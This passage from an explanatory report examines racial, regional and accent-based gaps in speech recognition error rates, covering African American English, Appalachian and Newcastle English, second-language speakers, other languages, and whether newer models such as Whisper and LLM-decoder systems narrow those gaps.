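Across the five systems, the estimates of c ranged from −1.0 to −3.1 points, and none differed significantly from zero. Their 95% confidence intervals ran from −7.9 to +3.7 points. The data are therefore consistent with simple addition, but also with a combined effect almost 4 points larger than the sum or almost 8 points smaller. The experiment also had little chance of detecting compounding, because cluster reduction barely affected the WER of whole utterances.

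The fourth experiment was more informative because it measured whether the system transcribed the cluster word correctly. Dropping the consonant lowered the odds of a correct transcription in every system except Whisper, and a missing "is" or "are" elsewhere in the utterance lowered them in all five. The harm from a missing verb therefore extends beyond the place where it is missing, but neither feature significantly worsened the other's effect.

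When the researchers repeated the tests on subsets of the data, one result suggested compounding, for the large wav2vec 2.0 model on utterances like "they walking" (p = 0.042). They ran 30 such tests, and one or two would reach this level by chance.

### How reliable are these estimates?

The study probably understates the effect of cluster reduction, because its labels for dropped consonants are unreliable. The two annotators agreed on only 60% of the words they both checked, and some of that agreement was luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

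kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.18, which implies that they would have agreed on about 52% of the words by chance. The alignment software that labelled the full dataset had a kappa of 0.29 with one annotator and 0.06 with the other.

If many of the words labelled "reduced" kept their final consonant, and many labelled "full" lost it, the measured difference between the two groups would be too small, and the true effect could be considerably larger than 3.2 points. The null copula doesn't have this problem, because the transcripts show whether the verb is there and people checked the labels. The comparison between the two features is therefore biased towards finding a larger effect for grammar.

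The effect of the null copula may also be overestimated. People use more dialect features when they relax, so an utterance with a missing "is" may contain other AAE features too. The researchers coded only two features, and their models accounted for differences between speakers but not for changes in one person's style. Some of the 9.7 to 13.6 points may therefore come from other features, or from differences in recording conditions between CORAAL's components. In utterances that also contained a cluster, the null copula added only 3.0 to 9.0 points, though those utterances may differ in other ways, such as length.

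Some of the measured harm would also disappear under a different transcription rule. Under CORAAL's rules, a system makes an error if it writes "she's happy" when the speaker said "she happy", but also if it writes "tes" exactly as the speaker pronounced it.

The five systems are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Whisper's tiny version has 39 million parameters, and the study included no system with an LLM decoder. Within each pair, the larger or better-trained model made fewer errors overall, but the null copula raised its error rate by more points than it raised the other model's. We can't assume that much larger systems would follow the same pattern.

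### Reconciling sound and grammar

Mojarad and Tang suggest prioritising grammatical features when collecting training data. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded that the gap came mainly from sound. The two findings do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

Cluster reduction can have a small effect even if pronunciation as a whole has a large one. The cluster experiment compared AAE speakers with other AAE speakers. Those who dropped the "t" in "test" and those who kept it probably had similar vowels, rhythm and ways of pronouncing "r", so the effects of those features mostly cancelled out. The identical-phrase test compared Black speakers with white speakers, so its result reflects every difference in pronunciation between the two groups, along with any difference in recording conditions.

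The total harm from a feature also depends on how often it occurs:

errors added per 100 words = occurrences per 100 words × extra errors per occurrence

Pronunciation features were about seven times as common as grammatical ones in the 2020 audit, so they would cause the same total number of errors if each occurrence caused a seventh as many.

We can roughly compare the effects of pronunciation and grammar by assuming that every pronunciation feature is as harmful as cluster reduction and every grammatical feature as harmful as the null copula, in utterances of similar length. For the base version of wav2vec 2.0, pronunciation would then cause about twice as many extra errors as grammar (7 × 3.2 compared with 11.1). For the larger Kaldi system, it would cause less than a third as many (7 × 0.6 compared with 13.6). These results depend heavily on the cluster estimate, which is the least reliable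 number in the calculation. The assumption is also doubtful, because a weakened "r" may be much more or less harmful than a dropped "t".

Even a reliable total for AAE wouldn't tell us how much each feature adds to the racial gap. White speakers also drop consonants and say "walkin", so what matters is the difference in how often the two groups use a feature:

contribution to the gap ≈ (rate among Black speakers − rate among white speakers) × extra errors per occurrence

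Koenecke and colleagues reported feature counts only for the CORAAL snippets, so the difference in feature frequency between their Black and white speakers is unknown. Mojarad and Tang included only utterances with a consonant cluster or a place for "is" or "are", so they can't estimate how much either feature adds to the error rate in ordinary speech. To measure how much each feature contributes to the gap, researchers would need to code many features in comparable recordings of both groups and estimate the effect of each while accounting for the others.

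For now, pronunciation is the better-supported explanation for most of the average gap, given the identical-phrase result and how rare grammatical features were in the audit. But the average is a poor guide to how recognition works for people who use AAE grammar often. Grammar could be a major source of errors for someone who leaves out "is" in every second or third sentence. This feature, the null copula, tends to be more common among speakers from lower social classes.

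## Which other accents and dialects are transcribed less accurately?

Researchers had found accent gaps in commercial speech recognition before the 2020 audit. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, examined captions on videos covering five dialects of English. The videos came from the "accent tag challenge", in which people identify their own language background. The captions were less accurate for speakers from Scotland and for women.

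*Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects and, according to Feng and colleagues, did not reproduce Tatman's earlier result for women, finding no difference between men and women. YouTube's captions again had a dialect gap, with the fewest errors for General American, and they also had fewer errors for white speakers. Bing's error rates varied too, but the differences could have been due to chance. Since the 2020 audit found more errors for men, Tatman's first result may have come from the particular videos she used.

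Neither study shows which sounds or words caused the errors. Later researchers have investigated this one dialect at a time.

### Appalachian English

In much of the American South, some vowels have moved towards the positions of other vowels in mainstream US English, a change called the Southern Vowel Shift. According to Michael Montgomery, who wrote a dictionary of Smoky Mountain English, "fist" can sound like "feest" and "feast" like "faced". A recogniser trained on mainstream vowels could therefore transcribe "fist" as "feast".

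Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how many errors the shift causes. People from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and a standard test passage. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a Dartmouth College research tool built on a traditional recogniser. DARLA got more vowels wrong for the Tennesseans, and the researchers traced 50.2% of the errors in the Tennesseans' transcripts to the shift.

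The shift could explain all of the difference between the groups even if it causes only half of the Tennesseans' errors. Suppose, for illustration, that DARLA got 30% of the Tennesseans' vowels wrong and 20% of the Pennsylvanians'. Half of the Tennesseans' errors would be 15 percentage points, which is more than the ten-point gap. Vocabulary and grammar are unlikely to explain any of the gap, because everyone read the same texts.

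DARLA is a weak system by current standards. In *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, its WER on speech from the Appalachian region was 59.5% for Southern speech and 47.2% for Midland speech. But Lai's summary for the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors Webinar* in December 2026 mentions a spot-check with a newer end-to-end system, which suggests the errors persist.

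Lai also looked at what the speakers said about their accents in interviews. Even for those who described adjusting or suppressing their accents, the recognition errors came largely from shifted vowels. She suggests that people can change the words and features they notice, but mostly can't control these vowels consciously. The analysis is exploratory, but if she is right, asking people to "speak properly" to a machine wouldn't help much.

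### Newcastle and other British accents

Newcastle English, often called Geordie, has a distinctive accent, vocabulary and grammar, all of which could cause errors. In *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) tested four recognisers on spontaneous speech from the area. Google's and Deepgram's systems had error rates of 40% to 60% on a sample. Rev AI, the best of the four, averaged 32% on the full collection, even when set to British English.

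Two phoneticians then listened to the audio and tried to link each of Rev AI's errors to a feature of the dialect. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, extended this work to 3,005 errors on 83 speakers. The examples below come from both articles:

| Kind of error | Share | Spoken | Rev AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
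| Pronunciation | 60.8% | failed | field |
| Local words and place names | 19.6% | nowt (nothing) | now |
| Dialect form replaced with a standard one | 9.8% | me life | my life |
| Grammar | 7.8% | me own (my own) | New Orleans |
| Missing plural "-s" | 1.3% | flats | flat |
| American spelling | 0.7% | maths | math |

Vowels caused more than 60% of the pronunciation errors. In southern English speech, the vowels in "tray" and "coat" glide from one sound to another, but many people in Newcastle hold them steady. Rev AI transcribed "tray" as "tree" and "coat" as "called". It also often made errors when speakers partly closed the throat while pronouncing "p", "t" or "k" between vowels, transcribing "skipping" as "skiing" and "patent" as "paint".

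Serditova and Tang tested the explanation for the steady vowels by measuring them in recordings of 12 speakers. The speakers with the most transcription errors on these vowels tended to have shorter glides than the standard ones, or glides in a different direction. However, two women had fairly similar vowels, and one had one error while the other had five. The measurements support the explanation, but they don't show how strong the link is across the whole community, because Serditova and Tang chose the speakers for their high, medium or low error counts.

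The local word "aye", meaning "yes", caused about 200 of the errors, going by the article's percentages. That is a third of all the vocabulary errors and nearly as many as the whole grammar category. In the smaller 2025 sample, two men used "aye" constantly, and Rev AI got it wrong every time. Vocabulary's share of the errors therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes people who say "aye" a lot.

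The share of errors attributed to grammar depends on how the researchers sorted them. They put the transcription of "me life" as "my life" in a separate category because the meaning stayed the same, although "me" for "my" is a feature of Newcastle grammar. Pronouns made up 56.5% of that category. Counting them as grammar errors would raise the grammar share from about 8% to 13%.

The percentages also leave out errors that the phoneticians couldn't link to the dialect, including those caused by noise or people talking over each other. They show which dialect features cause the most errors, but not how much of the 32% error rate is due to dialect.

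Serditova and Tang cite a 2022 study by Nina Markl in which commercial systems also had higher error rates for speakers from Scotland and northern England than for those from the south. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* reports that Google's recogniser did worse on marginalised British varieties than on non-marginalised ones at similar speaking rates, and that speaking more slowly did not consistently help people with marginalised accents. The recogniser did worse still on speakers who used more features of those accents, much as error rates for Black speakers rose with dialect density in the 2020 audit.

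*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on speech from 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, nine of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most replaced words with similar-sounding ones, and most of these substitutions changed the meaning. For instance, "any sort of music or radio" became "any sort of music already". In an earlier study of West Yorkshire speech, Harrington found "a bit of dessert" transcribed as "a bit of Giza".

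The true error rate may be higher than 10%. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, so they may have missed plausible mistakes. They warn that reading a transcript can influence what people hear. They also left out 69 stretches of speech that they couldn't understand, and CrisperWhisper had produced text for 57 of them.

### English around the world

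Mojarad and Tang cite a 2024 study by Calbert Graham and Nathan Roll in which Whisper was more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones. They also cite an audit of popular English recognition services by DiChristofano and colleagues (2023), in which accuracy was related to the geopolitical standing of the speaker's country of birth, even after the audit adjusted for linguistic factors. That standing may be a proxy for how much speech developers have collected from people born in the country, since it can't itself affect how a recording sounds.

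Some of the largest gaps affect people who have spoken English all their lives. Serditova and Tang summarise tests of Whisper and a leading commercial system on the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus. Both systems did reasonably well on US, southern British, South African and Irish English, but their error rates on Jamaican and Nigerian English exceeded 20% to 30%. Markl and McNulty note in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) that Mozilla's DeepSpeech did significantly worse on Indian English and AAE than on mainstream US English.

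The clearest comparison between native and second-language English speakers comes from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph. *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) tested ten models on it, and all ten made more errors on second-language speakers. Nvidia's Canary-1B had an error rate of 0.8% for native speakers and 4.0% for second-language speakers. The second rate is five times the first, but the difference is only about three errors per hundred words. The paragraph is easy to transcribe, and a conversation would probably produce more errors for both groups.

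Roll and Graham also grouped speakers by their first language. Canary-1B had an error rate of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, which use pitch to tell words apart, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress, like English. They suggest that speakers carry over pitch and rhythm from their first language. But they don't say how each group's recordings were divided among the corpora. If more of the tonal-language speakers came from the harder corpora, that would explain some of the difference.

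Speech recognisers' errors on second-language English seem to follow patterns. O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation in L2 Englishes*, traced how particular pronunciations led one recogniser to mistake one sound for another. Its mistakes were consistent across speakers with similar varieties of English.

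Speaking speed also affects accuracy. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023) tested YouTube's captions and Whisper on thousands of online lectures from India. Both systems inserted more extra words when the lecturer spoke slowly than when the lecturer spoke fast. Together with the British results from Google's recogniser, this suggests that speaking slowly does not reliably produce a better transcript.

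### Dutch, German, Mandarin and Irish

English has far more transcribed speech available than most languages, so other languages show what happens when developers have less to work with. Feng and colleagues trained a traditional recogniser on 483 hours of Dutch from the Netherlands, leaving out the Dutch of Flanders, in northern Belgium. They then tested it on people from both places. These are the error rates when people read aloud:

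| Region | Children | Teenagers | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 38.2% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| West | – | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| Transitional | 33.2% | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| South | 34.8% | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Flanders | 52.1% | 40.5% | 29.9% |

The error rate for Flemish teenagers was about twice that for Dutch teenagers, perhaps because the system hadn't encountered Flemish speech in training. Older people from the south of the Netherlands also had twice the error rate of older people from the north, even though the training data included speakers from all over the country. This comparison included only 16 southerners and 17 northerners. The system often misrecognised the Dutch "g", which southerners pronounce differently. When reading aloud, southern teenagers did not have a higher error rate than northern teenagers, perhaps because regional accents are weaker among the young.

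Non-native speakers of Dutch had an average error rate of 55.9% when reading aloud, compared with 26.1% for native speakers from the Netherlands. Among adult learners, the rate was almost the same for beginners (57.2%) as for people two levels higher (57.0%). Feng and colleagues suggest that learners at these levels mainly improve their vocabulary and grammar, while the recogniser has trouble with their pronunciation.

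A later study by the same group covered Mandarin as well as Dutch, and both traditional and end-to-end systems. According to Mojarad and Tang, it concluded that differences in pronunciation between groups explain only a fraction of the bias. The rest could come from speaking rate, word choice or how a system learns from its data. The group also concluded that remedies need to suit the language and type of system.

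German dialects differ from the standard language in vocabulary as well as sound. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) compares Whisper large-v3's output with two reference transcripts, one in dialect and one in Standard German. Whisper correctly transcribed 86% of the words that were identical in the two references, and 75% of those that differed only in pronunciation or word form. When speakers used a word specific to their dialect, Whisper made an error 63% of the time.

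Training on equal amounts of each dialect may not make a recogniser equally accurate on all of them. Lonergan and colleagues (2023) trained recognisers on balanced data for Irish, which has several regional dialects and no single spoken standard, but according to Mojarad and Tang, accuracy still differed between dialects. One possible reason is that similar dialects benefit from each other's recordings, while a more distinct dialect has only its own.

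### Do the causes match those for AAE?

Pronunciation is the leading cause of dialect errors in Newcastle and the best-supported explanation for most of the accuracy gap between Black and white Americans. The sounds involved differ, though. In Newcastle and Appalachia, the evidence points mainly to vowels. Research on AAE has concentrated on consonants, such as the dropped "t" in "test", which had only a small effect on the error rate of whole utterances.

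Vowels may therefore explain some of the AAE errors that the best-known consonant features don't. One candidate is the single-sound vowel in words like "time", which came up in Lai and Holliday's work on rhythm and is also part of the Southern Vowel Shift. A recogniser that handled this vowel better might make fewer errors for both Black and white Southerners without necessarily narrowing the gap between them.

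Local vocabulary seems to matter more in Newcastle and in German dialects than in AAE, but the researchers measured it differently. Serditova and Tang counted words that the system got wrong, while the 2020 audit checked only whether a system could output each word. To compare the dialects properly, researchers would have to count errors on AAE words such as "finna".

Grammar causes few of the transcription errors in Newcastle, but as with the null copula in AAE, it may still matter a great deal to some speakers. It accounted for a larger share of errors for working-class speakers (12%) than for middle-class speakers (7%).

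### Why error rates from different corpora can't be ranked

It is tempting to put all these numbers in one list, with Newcastle at 32%, Bradford and Leicester at 10%, and so on. But the same system can have very different error rates on speakers of the same general kind. Roll and Graham's results for Canary-1B on five collections of second-language English show how much the recordings matter:

| Collection | Type of speech | WER |
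|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | Everyone reads one paragraph | 4.0% |
| L2-Arctic | Reading, in controlled conditions | 7.1% |
| ALLSSTAR | Spontaneous and partly planned speech | 9.4% |
| Cambridge Phonetics | Language assessments | 15.9% |
| Speak & Improve | Online speaking practice | 16.7% |

The highest error rate is four times the lowest. The collections differ in their speakers' first languages and command of English, and in their tasks and microphones, so we can't say how much each contributes to the gap. An accent found only in the collection with the highest rate would look much harder to recognise than one found only in the collection with the lowest, even if the accents made no difference.

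The British figures have the same problem. CrisperWhisper got about 10% of the content wrong in Bradford and Leicester speech, while on Newcastle speech it did worse than Rev AI, whose error rate averaged 32%. These figures don't show that Newcastle English is three times as hard to transcribe, because the men in Bradford and Leicester talked in a quiet room with microphones around their necks, and the researchers cut out the other person's speech. The researchers also counted errors differently. When CrisperWhisper wrote "some of us" for "summer's", they recorded one error, but a standard WER calculation would count three.

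Scoring rules vary between languages too. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) reports a WER of 16% for Puerto Rican women, the lowest of any group it covers. Its case-sensitive scoring counted a wrong capital letter as an error, whereas Roll and Graham converted everything to lower case first. The Spanish recordings also included no Puerto Rican men, so the study's ranking of countries partly reflects who was in the sample.

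Comparing gaps instead of raw error rates helps, because both groups in a well-designed study face the same task and scoring rules. But the size of a gap also depends on the task. Feng and colleagues tested their Dutch system on people talking to a machine as well as reading aloud:

| Task | Native | Non-native | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 26.1% | 55.9% | 29.8 points | 2.1 |
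| Talking to a machine | 39.8% | 61.4% | 21.6 points | 1.5 |

The system and the groups of speakers were the same in both rows, but the gap was much smaller when people chose their own words than when they read aloud. Error rates rose for everyone, but more for native speakers, whose reading had been much easier to transcribe. A gap measured on read speech in Tennessee therefore can't be compared directly with one measured in CORAAL's interviews. To find out whether AAE is harder for a recogniser than Appalachian or Nigerian English, researchers would need to record speakers of all three doing the same tasks on the same equipment, and score the transcripts by the same rules.

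## Have newer and larger models closed the gap?

Error rates from different corpora can't be compared directly, but researchers can run successive systems on the same recordings to see whether recognition is improving, and for whom. Suppose a new system halves everyone's errors, so that the 2020 audit's rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers become 17.5% and 9.5%. Black speakers get much better transcripts, and the absolute gap falls from 16 percentage points to 8, but their error rate is still 1.8 times that of white speakers.

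Most recent evidence shows error rates falling, but the gaps have narrowed in some tests and persisted or widened in others. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the gap for AAE in natural conversation on the latest commercial systems.

### Whisper's scores on CORAAL

OpenAI has released several sizes and versions of Whisper, which makes it the easiest system to follow over time. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, built an open counterpart to Whisper and listed both families' error rates on CORAAL and other test sets. These are Whisper's, from the smallest model to the most recent:

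| Whisper model | CORAAL, short clips | Average of 14 short-clip datasets | CORAAL, long recordings | Average of 7 long-recording datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 23.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 16.6% |
| base | 22.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% | 13.2% |
| small | 20.2% | 13.7% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| medium | 17.5% | 12.4% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| large-v1 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% |
| large-v2 | 16.2% | 12.1% | 19.6% | 10.1% |
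| large-v3 | 18.7% | 11.7% | 19.4% | 9.8% |
| large-v3-turbo | 18.6% | 12.1% | 19.3% | 9.7% |

The error rate on long CORAAL recordings fell by a third from the tiny model to the first large one, but later large versions barely changed it. Large-v2, released in December 2022, had an error rate of 19.6%, and large-v3, released eleven months later, had one of 19.4%.

On short clips, large-v3 did 2.5 points worse on CORAAL than large-v2, even though its average over all 14 datasets improved. Long recordings show no such setback. For short clips, the system always took the most likely next piece of text, while for long recordings it kept several candidate transcripts and could retry. Some of the setback may therefore come from how the system chose text rather than from what the newer model had learned.

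CORAAL had the highest error rate of the seven long-recording datasets for every Whisper model. Its error rate fell from about 30% with the tiny model to about 19% with large-v3-turbo, while the rate on TED talks fell from 5.5% to 3.1%. The difference between the two shrank from about 25 points to 16, but the ratio grew from 5.5 to 6.2. This comparison doesn't measure a racial gap, because rehearsed talks are much easier to transcribe than interviews. Whisper's CORAAL scores can't show whether the gap has closed without scores from similar interviews with white speakers.

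The same applies to Google's Universal Speech Model, which its developers first trained on 12 million hours of untranscribed YouTube audio in many languages. Chang and colleagues cite its 11.2% error rate on CORAAL as the best at the time. That is much lower than Whisper's, but the two developers may have used different parts of the corpus or different normalisation rules.

### Learning from untranscribed speech

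Models such as wav2vec 2.0 raised hopes for dialects with little transcribed speech, because they learn most of what they know about sound from recordings alone. Chang and colleagues tested this by comparing recognisers built on four such models with a baseline that had no pretraining. They trained all five on the same 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, then tested them on CORAAL and on young white speakers from across the country:

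| Recogniser | CORAAL | White speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 points | 1.15 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 points | 1.42 |
| HuBERT | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 points | 1.47 |
| WavLM | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 points | 1.32 |
| XLS-R | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 points | 1.35 |

Pretraining removed, on average, 51% of the errors on white speakers and 41% of those on CORAAL. The relative gap widened for all four models, and the absolute gap widened for three of them. The baseline had a small gap, but it got most words wrong for both groups.

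WavLM had the lowest error rates and was the only pretrained model with a smaller absolute gap than the baseline. Its training data included podcasts and YouTube videos as well as audiobooks, so it may have contained more casual speech, possibly including AAE. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained only on recordings of people reading aloud. Varied training data alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. XLS-R was trained on recordings in many languages, including telephone conversations, and did about as badly on CORAAL as wav2vec 2.0.

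Pretraining also did not weaken the link between dialect density and errors. One more AAE feature per ten words was associated with an error rate about 7 points higher in the baseline and 8 to 11 points higher in the pretrained models.

### Commercial and multimodal systems of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have tested a commercial system from 2025 or 2026 on both CORAAL and a comparable group of white speakers. The four commercial systems in Scott and colleagues' recent article date from 2022.

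The closest thing to a current test is the Open ASR Leaderboard. By March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues had added CORAAL to its track for long recordings, which includes systems from companies such as ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Google. Their article gives each system's average across the track's four datasets, while the separate CORAAL scores appear only on the live leaderboard. Those scores could be used to compare how well systems transcribe AAE, but not to compare results for Black and white speakers.

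Even less information is available about general multimodal models, which handle text, images and sound together. Brown University's CCV offers researchers Google's Gemini for transcription, but its *Comparing Speech-to-text Models* lists Gemini's word error rate as unpublished.

More evidence on AAE may come from new recordings. Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026), at Howard University, collected and transcribed more than 200 hours of people answering questions in AAE, and are using the recordings to evaluate Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram. *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (2026) reports that training Whisper further on old interviews from the American South improved its results on CORAAL, but the resulting system is a specialised research model.

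### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

In October 2026, Metzger and colleagues directly tested whether gaps shrink over time for accents other than AAE. They ran 16 systems on eight sets of recordings that none of the systems' developers had used for evaluation. The systems range from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025), with several versions of Whisper in between.

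Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language. One dataset covers accents of Britain and Ireland, and none covers AAE. In each, the researchers measured the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate:

gap = WER(highest-error accent) − WER(standard accent)

Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English in readings from *The Little Prince*. These are worst cases by design, so a comparison with the average of all the other accents would give smaller gaps.

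The researchers then tested whether later systems tended to have smaller gaps, using a rank correlation between release date and the size of the gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. Only two datasets showed a statistically significant decline:

- In L2-Arctic, where people read sentences aloud, the correlation was −0.60. Even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points.
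- In the British and Irish recordings, it was −0.75. But the gap widened again with each of the last few releases, and Omnilingual's was 9.2 points, about the average for the whole period.

The other gaps may also have narrowed, even though none showed a significant decline. With 16 systems, a correlation must be about −0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Some systems also had aims other than accurate English. Meta built MMS and Omnilingual to cover more than a thousand languages each, and a poor result from either weakens any downward trend.

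Some of the comparison groups are also tiny. L2-Arctic's unscripted recordings included no native speaker, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample to represent mainstream US English. Only the overall pattern across datasets is reliable, and it doesn't suggest that gaps disappear as systems get newer.

### Setbacks between one system and the next

The trends are weak partly because a newer system is often worse than an older one on some accents. The largest setback came with MMS in May 2023. Its error rate on short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher than that of Whisper large-v2, released five months earlier.

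To compare setbacks across accents, Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one had a higher error rate, and averaged the increases. They call this the mean degradation:

| Recordings | Standard accent | Highest-error accent |
|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read aloud | 3.9 points | 11.4 points (Vietnamese) |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | 7.5 points | 9.8 points (Korean) |
| Speech Accent Archive | 11.6 points | 11.7 points (Korean) |
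| British and Irish accents | 8.4 points | 16.5 points (Irish) |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | 2.5 points | 3.6 points (Vietnamese) |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | 1.2 points | 3.8 points (Cantonese) |
| ALLSSTAR, first list of short sentences | 2.3 points | 11.8 points (Nkore) |
| ALLSSTAR, second list of short sentences | 2.7 points | 14.1 points (Nkore) |

Setbacks were larger for the highest-error accent in all eight datasets, and significantly so in six. Part of this is expected, because a high error rate has more room to move up and down than one near zero. Whatever the cause, a company that switches to a newer recogniser runs little risk with mainstream US English but could make its product much worse for some other customers.

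This can happen even with a system that leads the rankings. In October 2025, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen had the lowest average error rate for short English recordings on the Open ASR Leaderboard, at 5.6%. On the first list of short sentences, it did 6.7 points worse on Nkore-accented speech than the first large Whisper model, released almost three years earlier. Whisper correctly transcribed "the salt shaker is empty", which Canary-Qwen transcribed as "the sword sheikah is empty".

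### What developers test, and what averages hide

Developers are unlikely to notice such setbacks unless they test for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in developers' technical reports, of which only 12 used a dataset meant to represent a range of accents. The reports on WavLM, MMS and Omnilingual included no such evaluations. The count of 12 leaves out CORAAL, which covers a single dialect and was used in only one evaluation, in OpenAI's report on Whisper.

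Even a dataset that contains many accents may not reveal a problem if developers report only its average. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech. The overall change in an average is each group's change multiplied by its share:

change in average = Σ (group's share of the speech × change in group's WER)

Suppose a new model's error rate rises by 20 points on the accented English. Those 29 hours are 1.6% of the total, so the average rises by only about 0.3 points. An improvement of a third of a point on everything else would cancel that out, and the developers would see no change in the average.

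Averaging over datasets has the same effect. Whisper large-v3 did 2.5 points worse on short CORAAL clips, but this added less than 0.2 points to its average over 14 equally weighted datasets. A 3.6-point improvement on CallHome, a set of telephone calls, more than made up for it.

### The same prompts from different groups

In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on about 43,000 recordings, comparing results across speakers' ethnic groups and accents. For ethnicity they used Fair-Speech, the collection of voice commands that Veliche and colleagues recorded on mobile devices. Its speakers worked from the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary can't explain much of the gap.

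Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups on all nine models. The table compares them with white speakers:

| Model | Decoder | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | None (CTC) | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | Learned from transcripts | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | Learned from transcripts | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points | 1.3 |
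| Whisper large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LLM | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Granite Speech 2B | LLM | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.5 points | 1.3 |
| Granite Speech 8B | LLM | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |

Whisper's results are the best evidence that a larger model can nearly close a racial gap. From small to large-v3, the error rate fell by more than 8 percentage points for Black speakers and by about one for white speakers. The remaining difference of 0.8 points wasn't statistically significant. For the other eight models, the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups didn't overlap. Those intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers resampled individual recordings rather than speakers.

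Whisper large-v3's small gap is partly due to an unusually high error rate for white speakers. That rate was nearly three times its rate for Asian speakers and over three times Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's rate for the same white speakers. Age may be a factor. People aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group on Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) but the lowest on Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (2.8%). If the white speakers in Fair-Speech were older on average, Whisper's high error rate on this age group's recordings could be masking a racial gap.

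Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLM decoders don't amplify racial bias. They measure fairness by dividing the highest error rate of any ethnic group by the lowest. Granite Speech 8B was the fairest competitive model by this measure, with a ratio of 2.3 compared with 3.1 for Whisper large-v3. But Whisper's ratio is high partly because it did so well on Asian speakers, the group with its lowest error rate.

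All five LLM systems had wider gaps between Black and white speakers than Whisper large-v3 did, in both absolute and relative terms. Four of the five also made more errors on Black speakers' speech than Whisper did. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B made fewer, but its relative gap was still 3.0.

This doesn't show that LLM decoders cause racial gaps. The systems also differ in their training recordings and in how they process sound, and Whisper small had a wider absolute gap than any of the LLM systems. But the conclusion that LLM decoders don't widen racial gaps depends on the choice of measure and comes from prompted speech, which probably contains little AAE grammar.

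### Hallucination on Indian accents

The same large Whisper model that nearly closed the racial gap had trouble with Indian accents. Ginjala and colleagues measured this on 511 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud:

| Whisper model | WER | Substitutions | Insertions | WER without insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
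| medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

Large-v3 confused fewer words than the smaller models and would have been the most accurate of the three if it hadn't inserted so many extra words. Its insertion rate was 9.62% on Indian accents and under 1% on American ones. Of its 495 inserted words, 43% came from loops in which it repeated a phrase, and 48% were function words such as "the". The rest changed the content, as when it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

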